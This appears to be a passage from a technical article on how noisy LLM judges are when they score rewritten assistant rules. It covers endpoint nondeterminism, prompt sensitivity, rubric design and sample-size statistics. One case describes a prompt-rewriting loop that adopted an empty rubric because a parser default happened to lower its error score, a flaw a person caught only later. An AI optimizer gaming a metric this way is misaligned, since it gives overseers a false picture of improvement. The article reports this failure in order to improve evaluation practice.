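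Tamba then made 690 calls across two providers, three model sizes and five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped even when top_k = 1 also limited the model to the most probable token. With a pass/fail threshold, a small numerical disturbance can therefore reverse a safety verdict. The items were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary items flip.

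It is also becoming harder to use a temperature of 0 as a fix. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting. Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026).

Agent software can also hide the temperature setting. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a Claude Haiku judge ran both through direct API calls and through an agent program that sent items fifty at a time and offered no control over temperature. Agreement between repeated runs was lower through the agent program, and on one of the four tasks it was only 0.684. Grouping the items may have contributed as much as the lack of temperature control.

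### An audit of shared endpoints

Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know if a judge could predict, from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem, whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered how repeatable the judge had to be, fixing the thresholds in advance so that they could not relax them later. The judge failed twice, and the planned study never took place. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* is their audit of why it failed, covering 52,988 attempted requests to shared endpoints (commercial API addresses where many customers use the same servers).

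In the first campaign, the model qwen3.7-plus judged four solutions to each problem at temperature 0. It answered with a single label, and Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by the probability it assigned to "correct". They repeated a tenth of the measurements and compared the original and repeated rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation had to be at least 0.90, but it was 0.400 over 31 usable groups.

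The probabilities had hardly moved, with a median change of 0.007, but the smallest gap between solutions in a group was far smaller, with a median of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In roughly 84% of problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of tasks caused this. The 0.400 is therefore a poor estimate of how judges behave in general, but a developer comparing two nearly identical versions of a rule may create the same situation without noticing.

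The second campaign tested the servers more directly. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests twice, at least 24 hours apart. In each request, the judge ranked ten solutions, again at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, and 78% were. Nothing in the servers' responses indicated a change, since every recorded field, including the model name, was the same on both days.

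Exact agreement on ten places is a strict test, because a single swap between neighbours counts as a failure. The top-ranked solution was the same in 95 of the 100 requests, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings agreed. The pairwise figure is more relevant for a loop that only has to pick the better of two replies.

Zhu and Zhang at first suspected that the model had drifted overnight, so they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% for runs on the same day and 80.0% for runs on different days. Over five further days, the medians were 81.5% and 81.0%. The variation was therefore present within a single day, and judging both rules on the same day would not have removed it.

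Changing provider did not eliminate the differences either. With the same 100 requests, the median same-day match was 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral. Mistral's API rejected the seed, so its requests were sent without one. OpenAI's responses include a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the server configuration. The fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, and runs with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than runs with different ones (88.4%). DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

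Zhu and Zhang ran an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant routines switched on. When requests arrived one at a time, 98.7% of rankings matched between runs. This fell to 89.3% with eight streams of other requests running in the background, only slightly above DeepSeek's 87.9%. These percentages exclude malformed rankings, which the judge sometimes produced. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figures to 92.8% without the background requests and 83.0% with them, and the second figure is within the range of the commercial services.

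This is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines Lab's result, in which 1,000 requests produced a single output. Batch-invariant routines should prevent background traffic from affecting the output, and requests on the quiet server weren't sharing a batch, so something else must have varied, which Zhu and Zhang don't identify. They tested one model on one type of graphics card and didn't record the driver version. They also compared a quiet server with a busy one but didn't compare the batch-invariant mode with the standard one, so the experiment can't show how much the mode helped. A developer who relies on the mode should repeat the test under the traffic that the judge will handle.

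### Why a fixed seed or a cached score doesn't help accuracy

Language models use pseudo-random numbers, determined by a seed, to pick tokens. Willison (2025) writes in *11th September 2025* that people often ask why a fixed seed doesn't make a model repeat its response. The response would repeat if the token probabilities were identical each time, but when batching shifts them slightly, the same random number can select a different token.

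A seed that works perfectly makes the judge return the same score on every run, but that score still contains random error. In the invented example, the reply's long-run mean at temperature 1 was 8.25. If a particular seed produced a 9, it would produce a 9 on every run. The measured $s_w$ would be zero, but the score would still be 0.75 points above that mean.

The developer has to change the seed to see the noise again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the seed to test refusals of harmful requests, which come from the same sampling process as judge scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Someone using only one seed would have seen one apparently firm decision for each prompt.

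A cached score also comes from a single run. Caching is useful for reproducing an old decision or saving money, but it can distort decisions in a loop that rewrites rules. If the current rules got their stored score on a lucky run, every later candidate has to beat an inflated score. Scoring the current rules again in each round avoids carrying the same error forward.

Deterministic serving makes the judge repeat the same reasoning for identical requests, but an early near-tie between possible next tokens may have determined that reasoning. Any resulting error is still arbitrary, and repeated runs can't reveal it because they all give the same score.

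### Settings to fix and log

Most of the useful precautions cost only some logging. The list below draws on Zhu and Zhang's recommendations and on the failures described above.

| Item | Fix | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A dated version, not a name that the provider can point at a newer model | The model name in every response |
| Sampling | Explicit values for temperature, top_k and seed where the API accepts them | The values sent, and any that the API rejected |
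| Reasoning and length | The reasoning mode and the output limit | Why each response ended |
| Request | The complete text, character for character | The full request and the raw response |
| Cache | Off for repeat measurements | Whether a response was a stored copy |
| Own server | Model weights, software and driver versions, type of graphics card | Other traffic during the run |

Logging the settings in the developer's own script isn't enough, because the provider may not receive or apply them. Zhu and Zhang lost a batch of 100 responses because the instruction to switch off reasoning never left their software, and every response hit the length limit before reaching a ranking. In another case, a provider accepted a length limit and then exceeded it 39-fold. They also cite Anthropic's documentation, according to which a fixed model ID keeps the weights constant but not the servers around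 them, so behaviour can still differ slightly.

Even with these measures, a judge on a shared endpoint will change some scores, so the developer should measure $s_w$ or the flip rate under the final settings. Temperature has little effect on other inconsistencies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a judge's preferences were for the same pair of answers. On the harder of two test sets, Qwen3-30B's instability score was 0.405 at temperature 0.1 and 0.415 at 0.9.

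Even with a fixed judge, scores can also differ because the replies differ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* graded one set of saved responses five times with the same Claude Opus judge, and the results supported the judge's repeatability. One of the four models had a low rate of unsafe answers in that set, but the low rate did not reappear when the researchers generated new responses from the same model files.

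## How the judge's prompt and rubric change the score

The repeat tests so far used the same judge prompt in every run. If a developer rewords that prompt without intending to change its meaning, the same replies can get different scores. Running the judge more times with the original prompt would not reveal this.

### A shift that repeated runs miss

In the earlier invented example, a judge at temperature 1 gave one of the support assistant's replies a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 10%, 55% and 35%. If the judge's prompt asks how "helpful" the reply is and the developer changes that word to "useful", the probabilities might become 5%, 40% and 55%. The mean score would then rise from 8.25 to 8.50, while the standard deviation would hardly change (0.62 before, 0.59 after). A thousand runs with the first wording would estimate its mean very precisely, but they wouldn't show that the second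 wording gives a different one.

This dependence on wording is called *prompt sensitivity*. If the new wording raised every reply's score by 0.25, it would not affect a comparison of two rules, because the shift would cancel, as a judge's constant leniency does. But a shift that varies between replies can distort the comparison. For example, if the word "useful" earns extra points for replies that begin by restating the problem, the measured gain of the new rule depends on which adjective the developer chose.

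### A test with equivalent wordings

To test for prompt sensitivity, the developer writes several versions of the judge's prompt that ask for the same thing, has the judge score the same saved replies under each, and checks how often the preferred rule changes. The developer also needs to run each version at least twice on the same replies, since judge noise alone will change some results.

For the support assistant, the developer might write four alternatives to the original prompt and score the 60 saved replies twice with each of the five prompts, keeping the judge at temperature 0. The gains below are invented.

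| Wording | Gain, first run | Gain, second run | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | +0.20 | +0.13 | New, both times |
| 2 | +0.10 | +0.17 | New, both times |
| 3 | −0.07 | −0.10 | Old, both times |
| 4 | +0.23 | +0.20 | New, both times |
| 5 | +0.03 | −0.03 | One each |

The ten runs form 45 pairs. In five pairs, both runs use the same wording, and in one of those five (20%) the runs disagree about which rule is better. The other 40 pairs compare different wordings, and the runs disagree in 20 of them (50%). The difference of 30 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the wording matters. Someone who had repeated only wording 1 would have seen the new rule win every time.

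*JudgeSense* uses the same kind of subtraction for individual verdicts and warns that it can mislead when a judge is noisy. Such a judge's verdicts already vary so much across repeated runs that rewording the prompt can reduce agreement only a little further, which can make the judge look insensitive to wording. The benchmark therefore reports, but does not interpret, results for judges whose repeated answers match less than 90% of the time.

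The wordings also have to be equivalent, which is hard to guarantee. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included a prompt that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated the disagreement for every judge. Its developers withdrew that version. The current version automatically checks that both wordings require the same labels, in the same direction and about the same quality, but no independent reviewer has confirmed that the wordings are equivalent.

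### What wording tests have found

Yagubyan ran a small wording test on 10 of the 29 questions, one from each category. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared every pair of answers 20 times under each prompt. The majority verdict changed with the prompt on two of the 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 5 of 20 cases in total.

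Even if the 20 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 25% would run from about 11% to 47%. They aren't independent, because both judges saw the same ten questions. The test also didn't repeat the 20 runs with the same prompt, so some of the five changes may be judge noise on close questions. Step-by-step instructions also change more than the prompt's wording.

*JudgeSense* is much larger, with 880 items and 25 judges, and it includes the missing baseline. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After the benchmark's developers accounted for similarities between judges from the same company, only the coherence and factuality losses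 clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest loss they consider practically important.

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on the prompt's wording. In the coherence test, Llama 3 8B gave all 250 summaries the same rating when the identical prompt was repeated, but changed a third of its ratings when the prompt was reworded. Claude Haiku's agreement fell from 99.8% with the identical prompt to 79.2% with the reworded one. Across the 25 judges, most changes in coherence ratings were one point. That is small for a single summary, but an accept-or-reject decision may depend on a gain of 0.20.

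In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested a range of judge prompts, each in five wordings, on 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 across repeated runs of the same prompt. The average across rewordings was far lower, though the paper gives it as 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another. Human raters given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

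Subasic and colleagues also checked whether rewording changed which of four models ranked first, which is closer to the decision made in a loop. For factual answers to SQuAD v2 questions, three of the four rewordings put a different model first. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed, even though individual scores on such open-ended tasks were among the least stable. This is probably because the models were far enough apart for their ranking to survive large shifts in individual scores, whereas two versions of one rule are usually closer together.

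The wording hardly affected correlation with human ratings. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording raised the correlation by at most 0.02 over the default. A developer who checks only this correlation could conclude that the wordings are interchangeable, even though they give many answers different scores.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) most clearly separates noise from the effect of prompt changes. GPT-4.1 compared two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts, at temperature 0 and in both answer orders. Rerunning the default setup changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts, but moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than the average for reruns of the two setups. The overall score moved by half a point, which is within chance.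 As in *ListQA*, most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

### Defining the score levels

Developers who find that scores depend on wording often try to tighten the rubric. One approach is to *anchor* each score level with a description. If the rubric defines an 8 as "solves the problem but leaves out one step the customer needs", the judge can compare the reply with that description and rely less on its own interpretation of an 8. In principle, this reduces variation caused by a vague term, such as "completeness" in Lau's study.

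Small details of the scale can change scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the judge's prompt changed roughly 30% of scores by one point, though some of these changes may be judge noise. Agreement with human scores changed much less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 439 of 495 scores either matched the human score under both prompts or differed from it under both.

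A tighter rubric may also be meant to correct errors that the judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found that these were the larger problem. Nine of twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80, a common standard, with a single score per essay, and the other three needed only two. But each judge had its own consistent bias. Better definitions could help reduce that bias, which more repeats can't correct.

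One practitioner, Wahi, tried to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt over six rounds, with discouraging results. The judge rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi wanted to bring its ratings closer to reference scores.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to curb generous scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
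| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a fault in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

In rounds 2 to 5, the exact-match rate never rose above the original 46.3%. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the judge's output, and it gave the best result on both measures. Wahi concludes that a model may not follow a rubric but has to follow a required output order.

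The differences are small when counted in directories. The first five rounds matched the reference on 23 to 25 of 54 directories, and round 6 matched on 28, five more than round 5 but only three more than the original prompt. Each round ran once. Even if round 6 gained five matches over round 5 and lost none, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided 6% of the time (two-sided sign test). The larger drop in mean error makes the improvement more plausible, but the comparison needs to be repeated.

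Senior engineers produced the reference scores for 15 directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. On the 15-directory subset that Wahi used to tune the judge, the final prompt reached 80% exact matches, compared with 51.9% on all 54. A developer who tunes a rubric on a few human-rated replies should expect a similar drop on other replies and keep some rated replies aside to check for it.

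### Reasoning before the score

A judge's explanation can affect its score only if the judge writes the explanation first. For example, a judge that has just described a memory leak can use that description when it chooses the number.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict may improve agreement with people while making repeated scores less consistent, because the reasoning can differ between runs. Wahi measured only agreement. In Yorke's experiment, reruns changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes in the four setups where GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the four where it returned only a verdict.

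Asking for the verdict alone appeared to make the judge more consistent, but it also produced many more ties. With the default criteria, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The overall score for one model fell from 53.5 to 49.4, where 50 means that the two models are level, so it lost its small lead. The verdict-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, which may have contributed. Yorke did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the experiment can't show which version was more accurate. But a judge that calls nearly half of all comparisons a tie will often repeat its verdicts and miss many small improvements.

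### Fewer score levels

A scale with fewer levels produces similar steadiness. Suppose the judge's scores for a reply are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the ten-point scale. A simpler rubric replaces the number with a pass if it is above 7.5 and a fail otherwise. In both rows below, the new rule improves the reply by 0.3 points.

| Mean score, old rule | Mean score, new rule | Passes, old rule | Passes, new rule | Two runs on the old reply disagree |
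|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 8.9 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 3% |
| 7.5 | 7.8 | 50% | 73% | 50% |

When a reply is well above the pass mark, its pass-or-fail verdict almost never changes between runs, but an improvement to the reply barely raises the pass rate. At the pass mark, the same improvement clearly raises the long-run pass rate, but two runs on the same reply disagree half the time. Each disagreement spans the full range from fail to pass, whereas a change from 7 to 8 spans one ninth of a 1-to-10 scale.

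In Yorke's reruns, outcome changes were also concentrated at the boundary. When the default setup was rerun, 43.4% of comparisons scored as exact ties in an earlier run changed outcome, compared with about 5% at the two largest margins.

Published measurements give limited support for using fewer levels. When *JudgeSense* converted the five-point coherence ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss from rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The judges had already given their ratings before the conversion, so they had not become more stable. The loss fell because changes within a category, such as from 4 to 5, no longer counted.

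Subasic and colleagues call a related effect the "binary paradox". All five wordings gave the same answer on 32% of yes-or-no items, compared with 14% of items with longer scales. Many matches on yes-or-no questions happen by luck because there are only two possible answers. After correction for chance, agreement was lower on yes-or-no questions (0.21) than on questions with longer scales (0.28).

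LLM judges seem to agree best with people when the scale has a moderate number of levels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales across a range of tasks and found the highest average agreement with human scores on a scale from 0 to 5. A scale from 0 to 10 was consistently the weakest, even when the reliability of the scores remained high. *PersistBench* (2026) tried rubrics with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples and found that three judge models agreed with each other best on the five-point version. Agreement between judges doesn't show how much one judge varies between runs.

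### Checklists and separate criteria

A checklist splits one broad score into many yes-or-no questions. For the support assistant, these might include "Does the reply name the correct refund period?" and "Does it tell the customer what to do next?" Each question is easier to answer consistently than "How good is this reply?", and the share of questions passed still gives a fairly fine scale. With ten questions, one changed answer moves the score by a tenth of its range.

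Judges answer well-written checklist questions very consistently. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 responses five times and gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of 510 checklist items. In a separate comparison on that benchmark, three newer judges from different companies agreed with each other less closely, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84.

How the checklist is written also affects how consistently the judge answers. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 answered 100 questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the smaller Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its answers varied on 2% of Sonnet's questions and 9% of Qwen's. The paper attributes the consistency to its instruction that each question must cover one point and make sense by itself. But both sets followed that instruction, so the experiment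 can't show how much it helped.

A question can also be stable because nearly every reply gets the same answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone, possibly because some requirements are easier to meet than others. In a comparison of two rules, a question that both sets of replies always pass contributes nothing, however stable it is, and a checklist full of such questions will show no gain.

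Scoring each criterion separately is a milder version of the same idea. The judge gives one score for accuracy and another for tone, and a program combines them, so the judge can't weigh accuracy against tone differently on each run. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes this as established practice in scoring text. Results from Subasic and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they reworded yes-or-no questions about dialogues, agreement was 0.26 for overall quality, 0.31 for whether a response was understandable and 0.39 for whether it was specific. These figures describe sensitivity to wording, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of separate criteria on repeat variance or on agreement with people.

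### Decomposed requirements in MADE

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built a checklist into a loop that improves solutions using only a judge's assessments. In their system, MADE, one model splits a user's request into requirements that can be checked separately. GPT-4o then marks each requirement as met or not met. If $v_i$ is 1 for a met requirement and 0 otherwise, a solution with $k$ requirements scores

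$$g(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

The loop keeps the higher-scoring half of its solutions as the basis for the next round. On DevAI, a set of software development tasks, the checklist score (the share of requirements met) rose from 48.5% to 61.9% over three rounds. But the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, apparently a difference of one task.

Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's stability by having it score generated charts repeatedly at a temperature of 0.8. The ICC was 0.895 for a single score and 0.988 for the average of ten. When they rescaled the chart images or added visual noise, the single-score ICC was 0.933. Scores for poor charts tended to vary more than scores for good ones, although at high temperature this pattern could have been due to chance ($p$ = 0.098).

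They present these values as evidence that decomposition reduces the judge's noise, but they never measured the same judge without decomposition. The correlations and $p$-values they report imply a sample of only about 15 charts. The charts also came from a loop that starts with crude attempts and refines them, so their quality varied widely. That raises the ICC, which makes the values weak evidence of how reliably the judge separates charts of similar quality. The stability test did not compare the judge's scores with people's scores.

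### Keeping the judge's prompt fixed

The judge must use the same rubric to score replies from the incumbent rule and the candidate rule. If the wording differed, the measured gain would include the whole score shift caused by the wording. In the "helpful" and "useful" example, that shift was 0.25 points, more than the 0.20-point gain claimed for the new support rule.

The software that reads the judge's answer can also change the score. In an early prototype, Wahi's loop rewrote the judge's prompt and kept whichever version came closest to the human scores. One candidate replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. On average, 3 was closer to the human scores than the original judge's generous ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the empty rubric. A person found the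 fault only when checking the results.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a similar problem with debates between two judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. When their software couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't save the raw responses. Some debates appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but they couldn't tell how much of that gain came from the substituted votes rather than the debate. They recommend keeping full logs and running significance tests only on items for which both judges gave readable answers.

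They also tested 18 steps from one judge model to a newer or larger one. Only two brought a statistically reliable improvement in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. Switching to a newer judge in the middle of a run may therefore not improve accuracy, and it makes scores from before and after the switch less comparable.

Sometimes the judge's prompt has to change, for instance because the rubric contains a mistake. The assistant's saved replies remain usable, so the developer doesn't need to generate new ones, but the judge has to score these again:

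- the replies under the incumbent and under every candidate still in competition
- the replies under the original rule, if its score serves as the bar for acceptance
- the repeated runs used to estimate $s_w$
- any human-rated replies used to check the judge's accuracy

If only the parser or the treatment of ties has changed, the developer can apply the new version to the saved raw responses without calling the judge again. Scores from before and after a change don't belong on the same progress chart unless the judge has rescored the older replies.

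A frozen wording repeats its errors in every round, so the developer should run the wording test before the first one. If the preferred rule changes with the wording, the developer can clarify the ambiguous part of the rubric or score every rule under several frozen wordings, which is one form of judge panel. The developer should not choose the wording that makes a candidate look best after scoring it.

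## Comparing the noise with the gain a rewrite claims

In the support example, the mean score rose from 8.10 to 8.30 over 30 conversations, with one score per reply. To tell whether this 0.20 rise is more than noise, the developer needs its standard error, which comes only partly from judge noise ($s_w$).

### The variance of a measured gain

Take a single conversation $i$ with one saved reply under each rule. If the judge scored both replies thousands of times, the two averages would settle at long-run values. Let $\delta_i$ be the new reply's long-run value minus the old reply's. In practice the judge scores each reply only $k$ times, so each average misses its long-run value by a random error with variance $s_w^2/k$. The measured difference contains both errors:

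$$d_i = \delta_i + e'_i - e_i$$

The variances of independent errors add up, even though the formula subtracts one error from the other, so the judge contributes $2s_w^2/k$. The differences $\delta_i$ also vary between conversations, with a standard deviation of $s_d$. The measured gain is the mean of $n$ such differences, which gives it a variance of

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{s_d^2 + 2s_w^2/k}{n}$$

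Its square root is the standard error of the gain.

The $s_d$ term covers variation from the choice of conversations and from randomness in the assistant's replies. Scoring the same replies again doesn't reduce it, but adding conversations reduces both terms.

If the assistant writes $m$ replies to each conversation under each rule, the two parts of $s_d$ separate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(s_{\text{item}}^2 + \frac{2s_{\text{out}}^2}{m} + \frac{2s_w^2}{mk}\right)$$

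Here $s_{\text{item}}$ is the spread of the rule's average effect across conversations, and $s_{\text{out}}$ is how much the quality of a reply varies from one attempt to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a single model's score in the same way. Variation between attempts can account for much more of the variance than variation between conversations when the two systems are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on 500 coding tasks, and the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the randomness of the answers. Two versions of one rule are also closely related, so the same may hold for them.

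Setting the judge's temperature to 0 shrinks $s_w$, but the variance can reappear in $s_d$. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, differences between questions contribute a variance of 1/12 and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, so differences between questions contribute the full 1/4. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that gives a pass or a fail. In this case, temperature 0 would not reduce the total variance for a single run, and it would remove the option of reducing the random part by averaging repeated runs.

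The formula covers only random error. A judge's bias towards one rule's replies moves the measured gain itself and leaves the standard error alone.

### Why both rules need the same conversations

Suppose the long-run scores of the replies vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points under each rule, because some customers have harder problems. If the developer tested the old rule on 30 conversations and the new rule on 30 others, this spread would count twice. With $s_w$ at 0.60 (Yagubyan's rough figure for two small OpenAI models), the standard error would be

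$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2 \times 0.60^2}{30}} = 0.42$$

When both versions are scored on the same conversations, differences in difficulty mostly cancel. The remaining variation is $s_d$, the standard deviation of the score differences between versions. If $s_d$ is 1.0, the standard error falls to 0.24. Judge noise doesn't cancel, because the judge makes a separate random error on each reply.

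Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level if the analysis ignores the pairing. The threshold falls to 8 points with a paired analysis, and to 2 to 4 points if the paired analysis also averages over several answers per problem. Pairing requires only keeping the score for each item.

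### The standard error of the 0.20 gain

With 30 conversations and one call per reply, judge noise alone gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.60^2}{30}} = 0.155$$

The value of 1.0 for $s_d$ is an assumption, but a developer can estimate it from the log. The standard deviation of the measured differences already contains the judge noise, so its square is $s_d^2 + 2s_w^2/k$. If the log showed a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, subtracting 0.72 from its square would leave an $s_d$ of about 1.0. (Dividing the 1.3 by $\sqrt{30}$ gives the full standard error directly. Adding judge noise on top of that would count it twice.)

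The total is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2 + 2 \times 0.60^2}{30}} = 0.24$$

The measured gain of 0.20 is less than one standard error. If the new rule were no better than the old one, a measurement like this would still show a gain of 0.20 or more about 20% of the time. If every new reply were as good as the one it replaced, judge noise alone would produce a gain that large about 10% of the time.

The new rule may still be useful. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to +0.67, so the data are consistent with a small loss, no change or a respectable improvement. The interval is probably a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that standard error bars like these, which assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, do not estimate uncertainty adequately on small test sets. They advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items.

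### How small a gain a test can detect

Before running a test, the developer can work out the *detectable gain*, the smallest true improvement that the test would reliably tell from zero. This takes two choices. In a one-sided 5% test, the measured gain has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, a bar that a worthless candidate clears 5% of the time. To clear the same bar 80% of the time (80% *power*), a candidate's true gain must lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. The detectable gain is therefore about 2.49 standard errors. Solving for the number of items gives

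$$n = 6.18 \times \frac{s_d^2 + 2s_w^2/k}{\Delta^2}$$

For a true gain of 0.20 in the support example, that is 6.18 × 1.72 / 0.04, or 266 conversations.

| Conversations | Standard error | Detectable gain | Detectable gain with a noiseless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 266 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1,064 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Halving the detectable gain takes four times as many conversations. Even with a perfect judge (last column), the selection set of 30 would be far too small to detect a gain of 0.20, because the new rule's effect varies so much between conversations. The requirement of 266 conversations also depends heavily on the assumed $s_d$. It would fall to 150 if $s_d$ were 0.5 and rise to 460 if $s_d$ were 1.5.

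With 30 conversations, a true gain of 0.20 passes the test only about 21% of the time, so most improvements of that size are missed. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), which deals with people rating machine translation, warns that habitual use of such weak tests also raises the share of false results among the significant ones. If 10 of 100 candidates have a true gain of 0.20 and the other 90 have none, the weak test passes about two of the 10 and four or five of the 90. With 266 conversations, it would pass eight of the 10 and still four or five of the 90.

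For pass-or-fail scores, Wang gives a rule of thumb that can be used without an earlier log. The variance of the paired difference between two models is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of items that pass. If 80% of replies pass, the variance is about 0.16, and detecting a rise to 85% takes about 396 conversations. Fewer may be enough to compare two versions of one rule, since they may differ less than two models do. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this kind of calculation for right-or-wrong scores and can also simulate cases where the same items are hard for both systems.

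The company Basedash benchmarked a new model that cost 70% less than its default and scored 55.9%, compared with the default's 63.1%. Basedash's engineers calculated that the benchmark could detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so they couldn't distinguish the 7-point loss from chance. They estimate that most of the changes they ship, such as edits to prompts and tool descriptions, are worth 1 to 3 points. By the square-root rule, detecting a 3-point change would take about 11 times as many items, and a 1-point change about 100 times as many. They don't report whether a judge did the scoring, but the same calculation applies if one didn't.

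### Counting the items correctly

The $n$ in the formula is the number of independent items, and it is easy to overcount them. Suppose the developer scores all 60 support replies five times each and feeds 150 differences into a standard formula as if they came from 150 conversations. The formula returns a standard error of 0.107, and a gain of 0.20 passes the one-sided 5% test. The correct figure is

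$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2 + 2 \times 0.60^2/5}{30}} = 0.195$$

and the same gain is again only about one standard error. Both Miller and *evalci* warn against this mistake. The safe method is to average the repeated scores for each conversation first and then calculate the spread across the 30 averages.

Treating related conversations as independent causes a similar error. If 30 conversations come from six customers with the same broken router, they carry less information than 30 unrelated ones. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a version that accounted for the grouping of questions by passage gave 1.34. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one ninth as many independent questions. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting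 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing in which typical evaluation pipelines reported standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Weighting items unequally also widens confidence intervals. *MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, averages its datasets equally, although one has 40 items and some public ones have more than 800. Weighting by size would narrow its confidence intervals by 56 to 68%, but its developers kept the equal weights so that their own administrative texts would still count. Similarly, a selection set that gives a handful of rare complaints the same weight as hundreds of routine questions makes the complaints count but widens the confidence interval.

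### Published gains that a judge scored

Published rewriting experiments rarely include all the numbers needed for the formula. Many rely mainly on tasks with exact answers, which involve no judge noise. Most of the gains reported for the prompt optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 come from such tasks. The table below covers two experiments in which LLM judges scored the effect of rewritten rules.

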